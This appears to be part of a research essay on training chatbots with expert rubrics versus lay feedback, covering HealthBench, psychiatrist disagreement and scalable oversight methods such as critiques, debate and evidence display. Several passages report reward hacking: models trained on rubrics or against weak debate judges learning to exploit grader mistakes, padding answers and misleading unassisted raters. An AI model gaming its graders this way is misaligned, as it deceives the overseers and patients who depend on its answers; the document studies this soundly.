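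A leaderboard's scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the voters' judgement. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by Cohere Labs and cited by Lambert, examines how companies may have exploited a lack of transparency at LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to raise their scores. LMArena published several responses. If a company can try many versions of a model and publish only the best score, the selection example applies to whole models, and some of the company's apparent progress will be luck or persuasiveness.

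### What approval gets right

Training on ordinary people's approval made language models far more useful. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way, and their raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The benefit was not all presentation, since InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where a model should use only the information in the prompt. Anyone could see when GPT-3 ignored the instruction or rambled, as it often did.

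This fits the selection example. While outputs differ widely in ways that lay raters can judge, quality accounts for much of the variation in approval, so optimising for approval mostly improves quality. Once the obvious failures are gone, lay ratings become a weaker signal of quality, as Freitag and colleagues argued about machine translation, and the same training then mostly makes outputs more persuasive.

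Users also know things that experts don't. A person who asks for a birthday message knows whether it sounds like them, and a cook knows which ingredients are in the house. When someone asks for a short answer and gets an essay, their complaint is authoritative because they set the aim, even though an outside expert with a list of criteria might prefer the essay.

Negative feedback is particularly valuable. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its users' reactions over a single weekend helped expose a problem that its automated tests and A/B tests had missed. A developer can investigate complaints without training the model to maximise praise. But people only complain when they know an answer was bad, and a patient given the wrong methotrexate dose may not find out until they are ill.

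## What happens when experts set the standard instead?

A pharmacist would reject the daily methotrexate dose before any patient took it, but lay approval can reward an answer that recommends it. Developers may therefore prefer to let specialists decide what a good answer is. The main ways to turn a specialist's judgement into a training signal are preference labels, rubrics and written rules.

Preference labels need the least change, because the developer keeps the usual pipeline and replaces only the raters. The public dataset MultiPref does this for half of its labels. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models that uses the data. Each pair has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. An expert's label, like any preference label, doesn't record the reason for the choice,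 which could be a wrong dose or a clumsy sentence in the other answer.

In a rubric, a specialist states the reasons for a judgement by listing what an answer to one particular prompt should and should not contain, usually with points attached. A language model then checks each answer against the list. For the methotrexate prompt, a pharmacist might give 10 points for saying that the dose is weekly and take away 10 for suggesting a daily one. Checking which of the two an answer gives requires no knowledge of pharmacology.

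Written rules cover a whole class of conversations. Coyne describes a 2022 DeepMind project in which raters judged whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to how ChatGPT should behave with users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to it. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. Rules take less work to write than thousands of rubrics, but somebody has to interpret them in cases the rule-writers never considered.

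### From a criterion to a reward

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI built it to test models, but other researchers have also used it to train them.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, follow one case in detail. They work for Synduct, a company that makes a clinical assistant. In the case, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, and that the patient's blood pressure is still dropping after treatment with clotting factor. The rubric has four criteria:

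- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (+7)
- recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose (+8)

Synduct's assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but it gave no dose and never told the clinician to call for help. HealthBench adds the points for every criterion that applies, including the negative one, and divides by the total of the positive points:

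$$\text{score} = \frac{-10 + 7}{10 + 7 + 8} = -0.12$$

Scores below zero count as zero.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different formula for training. It also gives points for each fault that an answer avoids:

$$R = \frac{\text{positive points earned} + \text{points for faults avoided}}{\text{all points, ignoring signs}}$$

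| Answer to the haemophilia case | HealthBench score | Training reward $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets none of the positive criteria | 0 | 0 |
| Fluids only (Synduct's answer) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fluids, with a call for help at the end | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Fluids, with a call for help at the start | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| All of these and a specific dose | 1 | 1 |

A model trained with HealthBench's rule could not learn that mentioning fluids is an improvement, because the rule gives Synduct's answer the same score as one that offers no help.

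Mahmoud and colleagues train on such rewards using group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. If the model wrote the last four answers in the table, the average reward would be about 0.61, so an answer that left the call for help until the end would score below average and become less likely.

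Scoring with this rubric doesn't require fitting a reward model to anyone's preferences, which would implicitly apply a voting rule to them. But the physicians who wrote the rubric chose to award 10 points for an early call for help and 8 for a correct dose, and other physicians might have chosen differently.

### Do model graders agree with physicians?

To check its grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI asked physicians to mark whether answers met particular criteria and compared their marks with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 score of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

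F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria really met that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is a stricter test than plain accuracy because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

Newer graders do better. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports a figure of about 0.83 for its own grading model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against human experts in medicine and science, and the three scored between 0.79 and 0.81.

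Agreement between experts and model graders is weaker when the criteria are vague. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three people with psychiatric training and four language models scored the same replies to 1,000 requests for mental health support on seven qualities. The models gave systematically higher marks than the experts. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. The researchers averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before comparing them, so the results show whether a model ranks chatbots as the experts do, but not whether it agrees with them on single replies. Training depends on the scores of single replies.

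Several graders can also share a mistake. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas the human raters had agreed with one another 73% of the time. He thinks the two models rely on similar features of the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

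### Does expert feedback train a better model?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using different sources of reward. They then used the physicians' rubrics to score the copies on 1,000 other prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| A model grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
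| A model grader's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The reference answers are a proxy for expert supervision. Rubrics raised the score by 8 points without any expert input, and expert input added another 3 or 4. Physicians' rubrics helped about as much as good answers from which a model could write its own rubrics. Training the model only to imitate expert answers gave the lowest score, 20.4%.

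Models trained on rubrics have an advantage on the test because it consists of rubrics. However, in a separate experiment on science, rubric training also raised scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 7% relative to training on the grader's overall mark. The same researchers found that applying a fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, to every prompt worked less well than using rubrics for individual prompts. This is some evidence against relying on broad rules alone.

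None of these experiments included a model trained on lay labels. The most useful comparison would be between two identical models trained on the same pairs of answers, one with experts' labels and one with lay raters' labels, with independent specialists judging the results. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for chatbots. The closest precedent is the 2008 study of news headlines, in which simple programs often learned more from several lay raters than from one expert.

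MultiPref would make the experiment fairly easy, but its standard labels combine all four raters' choices by majority vote. If both experts prefer one answer and both crowdworkers prefer the other, the vote is tied, and *ResponseRank* excludes ties. This removes the pairs on which the two groups disagree most clearly.

Results from OpenAI's mental health work are encouraging but hard to interpret. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many ways besides clinicians' input. An automated test made a closer comparison, between the updated GPT-5 and the version from two months earlier. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 92% of the updated model's replies complied with OpenAI's guides, compared with 27% of the earlier version's.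 That test measures compliance with the guides, which is useful to know only if the guides are right.

### What specialists charge

Experts cost more than other AI trainers. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in its article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reports rates advertised by Mercor, which supplies experts to the leading AI labs. Doctors can earn $110–250 an hour and lawyers $60–150, while the average for all AI trainers in the United States is $31. Mercor's chief executive says the labs want three to four times as many experts as the company can provide. Much of the work is writing problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correcting its answer.

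At these prices, rubrics have a clear advantage over labels. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each prompt, so one pass through 3,500 prompts produces 56,000 answers. If a doctor paid $180 an hour spent five minutes on each answer, labelling them would cost $840,000, and the next pass would need new labels because the model would have changed. Writing 3,500 rubrics at half an hour each would cost $315,000 at the same rate, and the developer could reuse them.

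Developers would save more if models wrote the rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples missed much of the clinical detail in people's rubrics, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helped. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, then add and remove criteria. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's. A model trained on these rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival.

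A model's standard of quality can also differ from an expert's in ways that a more detailed rubric does not fix. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) judged sections of scientific papers with model-written rubrics, which at first ranked a model's text above expert writers' text. The rubrics were long lists of claims and results to mention, so they rewarded attempts to repeat the whole paper in one section and penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose. The ranking reversed only after another model revised the instructions for writing rubrics four times, using examples of expert prose.

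### Higher scores and worse answers

A model trained on rubrics can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, much as one trained on lay approval can learn to persuade. Mahmoud and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and scientific prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. They then rechecked the results with the three models they had tested against human experts.

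Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 82.9% of medical criteria. As training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader went on, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the medical criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, rising from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their grader, so some of the improvement they measured may come from credit that experts would reject. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since even the model trained with the weak grader improved on HealthBench for a while before slipping back.

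About a third of the mistakes involved criteria with two requirements, where the grader gave credit for meeting just one. A rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards* shows how much this can matter. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric's seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3.

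An answer that just says "about 150" gets 1.0 for the safe dose and 0.9 for avoiding the listed pitfall, or 36%. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's figures and recommends the full 780 gets 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the figures, or 32%. Another criterion, worth 0.7, asks for the steps of the calculation and a note that the dose should then be lower. If the grader gives credit for the steps alone, the riskier answer rises to 45% and wins. (Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark, which might prevent this.)

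Even a perfect grader would not make up for something the rubric left out. When the trained model had learned from the strong grader, panel members who had the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time on the medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

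The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other faults. A model can earn most of the points by adding material, and longer answers contained more false claims. These rubrics were machine-made. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%, but the researchers saw the same pattern with them. The judges were also models, so human specialists might have valued the extra completeness more.

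The same imbalance may affect doctors' own scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers that physicians wrote without AI scored lower on HealthBench than answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, OpenAI's leading models in April 2025. The models may have given better advice, but busy doctors also write short answers, which score fewer points.

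Mahmoud and colleagues found a simple way to tell when to stop training. They showed the model the rubric, let it answer, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the same point as the panel's scores, although the grader's scores kept rising.

Adding more negative criteria helps only if they are the right ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the negative criteria, or "pitfalls", from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models write weak pitfalls because predicting a serious mistake takes experience. A pharmacist knows that some patients mistakenly take weekly methotrexate every day, so listing such errors may be the best use of a specialist's time.

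### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

All of this assumes that experts broadly share a standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 replies.

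The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

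The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and all eight factors fell below that.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A, mean | Rater B, mean | Rater C, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
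| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Raters disagreed more where mistakes could be deadly. Scores for replies about suicide differed from the three raters' average by 0.598 points and those about self-harm by 0.566, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small. The paper's summary says disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602, than about those on suicide.

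In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Rater A put safety first, asking "could this hurt someone?" about each reply, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they offered little help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made them close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has little information about, and wanted its replies to be open about its limits.

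The psychiatrists' outlooks explain their boundary scores well. Rater C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. If A gives such a reply a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. On the study's scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still somewhat too directive, which neither psychiatrist thought.

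Hiring more psychiatrists would not change this. If others disagreed to the same extent, averaging the scores of 32 of them would raise the reliability for boundaries to 0.75, which counts as excellent. A second group of 32 would then produce much the same average, but that average could still be a compromise that few of them would defend. A model trained on it would learn the compromise as though it were the profession's view.

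The scale probably caused some of the disagreement. It combines stating that the chatbot is an AI with recommending professional care, and it has no obvious score for a reply that only recommends care. With two separate yes-or-no questions, A and C might have agreed on what each reply contained and disagreed only about how much a disclaimer matters. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further calibration would help, because one of the experts would have to give up a clinical philosophy. That seems right about how much a disclaimer matters, but a clearer scale could at least show which part of the disagreement is about values.

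Jafari and colleagues take Rater C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most harm, but on their printed scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm. By that scale, C found the replies less harmful and less adequate than the other two raters did. The ICC overstates the raters' disagreement because it falls when the replies are similar in quality. A typical score was only about half a point from the three raters' average.

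Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent psychiatrists in general, and the researchers present their result as proof that such disagreement can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. None of the three rated the same reply twice, so the study can't distinguish their stable views from their mood at the time. It also can't show that they want incompatible chatbots, since a warm reply that briefly reminded the user it came from an AI and named a specific place to get help might have satisfied all three.

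### Do other experts agree more?

Physicians in HealthBench seem to agree far better, since they split on only 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them marked. But when 77% of verdicts are "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Allowing for that gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, which is better than the psychiatrists managed but still modest. (Kappa and the ICC are not identical measures, so the comparison is rough.)

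OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a mental health reply was desirable. This rate is also hard to judge without knowing how many replies they approved. The kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they approved half, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they approved four in five. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which the ICC between clinicians was 0.43.

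The HealthBench physicians and the psychiatrists differ more clearly in why they disagree than in how much. In HealthBench, consistent differences between lenient and strict physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and excluding the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Among the psychiatrists, ratings depended heavily on who was rating. A HealthBench physician answers yes or no to a specific criterion that other physicians have already agreed on, which leaves less room for a personal philosophy than giving a mark out of five for "boundaries" does. Physicians have somewhat more room for their own philosophies when they decide what the criteria should be.

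Most of the variation in HealthBench, 81.8%, comes from how a particular physician reacts to a particular case, together with chance, rather than from the physician or the criterion alone. Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of it, but they found that missing information and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no such effect. When a conversation doesn't include a patient's age or medicines, physicians have to guess them and may guess differently. Rater B made the same point about the mental health replies.

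This suggests that a developer can first supply the missing facts and split vague criteria, then see how much disagreement is left. For the remaining disagreement, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they begin, keeping their ratings separate instead of averaging them, and passing the most disputed kinds of conversation to a person. A crisis line could also choose raters whose approach suits its callers, but the developer of a general chatbot can't know in advance whether a user will be curious or in danger.

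### Who counts as an expert?

Developers use quite different standards for who counts as an expert. MultiPref's standard is a relevant graduate degree. *ClinConsensus* had two groups of physicians, one made up mainly of residents, who are still in training, and the other mainly of senior doctors. Neither a degree nor a medical licence shows that someone can write a criterion that a machine will apply correctly.

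Whoever hires the experts also has some control over the standard. OpenAI defines the problem and drafts its mental health guides, then asks outside clinicians to review them. If it had hired mostly people like Rater C, ChatGPT might remind users far more often that it is not a professional, and the company could still truthfully say that psychiatrists had approved the chatbot's behaviour. Jafari and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose which expert perspectives they used. They add that patients, carers and community health workers have relevant experience too.

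*MDIA* (2026) warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company that issues a medical benchmark also sells models. OpenAI does both, having issued HealthBench and its successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks from clinicians' own conversations. The same caution applies to Synduct's report that its assistant scored 0.68 on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.

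Experts can also have a professional interest in the standard. Doctors and therapists gain when chatbots refer people to them, and medical rubrics commonly reward recommending professional advice. That recommendation is often correct, and no study cited here shows that self-interest influenced the criteria. But unnecessary referrals are hardest on people with little money or no clinic nearby. HealthBench does count needless emergency referrals as a mistake, and a developer could check other referrals against clinical guidelines.

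Experts who train AI may be helping to replace themselves, which gives them a reason to be less thorough. The models seem to be catching up anyway. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour.

### What the user knows better

Even an honest and competent expert writes a rubric without knowing the user's situation. The haemophilia rubric awards its 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help straight away. If the clinician is already in an intensive care unit with the team around the bed, the dose is more useful, and the clinician knows this but the physicians who wrote the rubric could not.

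The same holds for a person's aims and circumstances. A patient knows whether they can afford a second appointment, whether they live alone, and whether a warning will make them careful or frighten them into stopping their treatment. Rater C pointed out that such things affect how risky a reply is and that raters can't see them.

Experts can still decide which of these facts matter, even though only the patient can supply them. HealthBench includes criteria that reward a model for asking about important details that are missing. Physicians disagreed over this kind of criterion in 30% of cases, more than for any other kind. For the methotrexate prompt, a pharmacist could write a criterion that gives points for asking about kidney disease and other medicines, since both can make the drug more dangerous.

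## Can ordinary raters be helped to judge as experts would?

A lay rater who approves the daily methotrexate dose would probably reject it after reading the leaflet in the box. A developer could therefore keep its ordinary raters, help them with each output, and train the model on the verdicts they reach afterwards. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. It costs less than hiring experts, and unlike a rubric written in advance, it leaves the verdict to the raters. Many researchers hope it will keep working once models do things that no expert can check.

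### The sandwich test

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help in 2021, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The method is known as sandwiching because the model sits between non-experts, who can neither do a task nor check the model's work unaided, and experts, who can do both. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model using the help being tested. The experts then compare the result with the model's work under their own supervision. If the two are close, the same help might also work where there are no experts to ask.

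In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest kind of help, letting people question a chatbot. On two sets of hard questions, people who used the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and offer a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have just answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

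A rater who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a rater knows the answer to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 65%. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the rater knows the answer. Together they score 30% plus three quarters of the remaining 70%, or 82.5%. If the model improves to 95%, the combined score is 96.5%, so the rater adds 1.5 points to the model's score instead of 7.5. Once the model correctly answers every question the rater knows, the rater adds nothing.

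Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was usually right. (An answer key plays the expert here and in most of the experiments below, so the expert score is 100% by definition.)

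Participants scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. They answered correctly in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together themselves, which is the skill oversight requires.

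### Critiques

A critique points to a possible flaw, so the rater only has to check one claim instead of searching the whole answer. For example, given the critique "The leaflet says to take this drug weekly," a rater can easily check the leaflet, even if they would never have thought to question the dose.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested model-written critiques with 32 Chinese graduates. The questions came from mathematics and English exams, and the models generally answered them better than the graduates did. Some graduates answered alone, some first saw two AI answers, and some saw both those answers and two AI critiques comparing them.

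| Exam and model | Raters alone | With two AI answers | With AI critiques too | AI answers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 46.1% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 65.6% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Each exam had 64 questions, and the critiques raised the number of correct verdicts by two, one and five in the first three rows and lowered it by two in the last. These differences are too small to show that the critiques helped.

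Critiques written by people looked more useful than those written by models. On an easier mathematics exam, raters scored 66% alone, 83% after seeing two other people's answers and 91% after seeing people's critiques as well. Part of this gain comes from pooling effort, since a majority vote among five people working alone reached 82%. The models may just have been poor critics, and newer ones are probably better.

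*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found more flaws in summaries when they were given AI critiques. But people who find more flaws don't necessarily judge better, because they may also accept criticisms that are wrong.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that each side will expose any false claim the other makes.

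Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge claims about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

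The improvement is statistically significant but fragile. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to that level. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, a gap that size could be due to chance.

Earlier results on debate depended on who had which information. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, because quotations from it gave the judge new evidence. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Debate might therefore help a lay rater a good deal with a question about a drug dose, because the models can supply pharmacological facts that the rater doesn't know. It would help less with an argument that the rater can read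 in full but cannot follow.

Debate may also be least helpful to the people who most need correcting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with a single adviser, but those who already held mainstream views benefited most.

Training debaters on judges' verdicts rewards whatever arguments win. So far, the evidence on this comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback. Human judges have different weaknesses, and models trained without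 debate have already learned to mislead people who judge without assistance.

### Evidence without a verdict

Raters benefit most clearly from seeing the evidence but not the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker searched the web, quoted sources, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Judged against carefully collected labels from other people, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

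The researchers accepted the AI's judgement when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then showed different parts of the checker's output to different groups of raters. On the 280 hard sentences, individuals scored 69.3% without help and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations. No other display significantly improved scores.

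When the AI was right, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters with quotations scored 64.0% and those without scored 61.5%, which is not a significant difference. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed the verdict whether or not it was right, which raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong.

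Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters judged the hard sentences with the help of evidence. Part of that gain probably came from practice, since overall accuracy reached 90.3% in a later round with more experienced raters who had no help. In that round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence level made raters less accurate.

Genuine quotations can also mislead. Doctors sometimes give methotrexate on several consecutive days for certain cancers, so an assistant could support the daily dose with an accurate quotation about a different disease. A pharmacist would notice the mismatch, but the quotation might reassure a lay rater.

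### Smaller questions

Raters who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge parts of it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied this to planning websites. Their system works through a tree of topics and asks users to choose or rank a few options at a time, instead of asking them to describe everything they want. Users can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system then writes a full specification for the site.

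The researchers scored each specification by the share of the user's hidden requirements that it met. With GPT-5, specifications from ordinary conversation met 50% of the requirements, and those from the tree of questions met 67%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 36% and 55%. In these tests, another language model played the user and a third did the scoring. The only human user was one non-expert, who worked through ten cases. Scores in those cases also rose as the questions continued.

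Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning model on the users' own reactions, penalising it for questions that users answered with "don't care". In tests with GPT-5, this raised the score from 61.6% to 62.9%. Adding a reward for matching the hidden requirements, which stood in for an expert's evaluation, raised it to 65.9%.

This sort of help draws out what users want, and they are the authority on that. It helps less with requirements they have never thought of. A shop owner can say which payment methods to offer, but may not know to ask whether one customer could read another's records. A reader commenting on Cotra's post objected more generally that people may not understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions, and then a model can satisfy them with something that only looks good.

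Splitting an answer into claims can also help raters verify it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) ties the reliability of such checking to two rates: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these are at most 30% and 10%. A false claim then survives one check at most 40% of the time, and five checks at most about 1% of the time:

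$$(0.3 + 0.1)^5 \approx 0.01$$

The calculation works only if both limits hold for every check, whatever happened in the earlier ones. This condition is hard to meet because the model's answers influence what the rater asks next. If a model's answers to five follow-up questions all rest on the same error about methotrexate, the rater has in effect made only one check.

When a task is split into parts, some parts may still be matters of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, on which experts may well disagree. Splitting up the task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

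### Talking it over

In a discussion, the one rater who knows about methotrexate could tell the others. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The results were slightly better when the researchers combined individual answers into group verdicts without discussion. After a debate, simple majorities were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. But judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so a developer could train on the confident verdicts and collect more labels for the rest.

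Conformity may explain why discussion added so little. Carro and colleagues studied this in panels of seven AI judges given true or false beliefs about the subject. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a mistaken minority. In panels drawn from several models and given different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. People may behave differently, but the result suggests choosing raters with varied backgrounds and recording each person's verdict before anyone speaks.

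### When experts are outmatched too

In a sandwich experiment, someone always knows the right answer, but models now do some work for which nobody does, and experts need help judging it as well.

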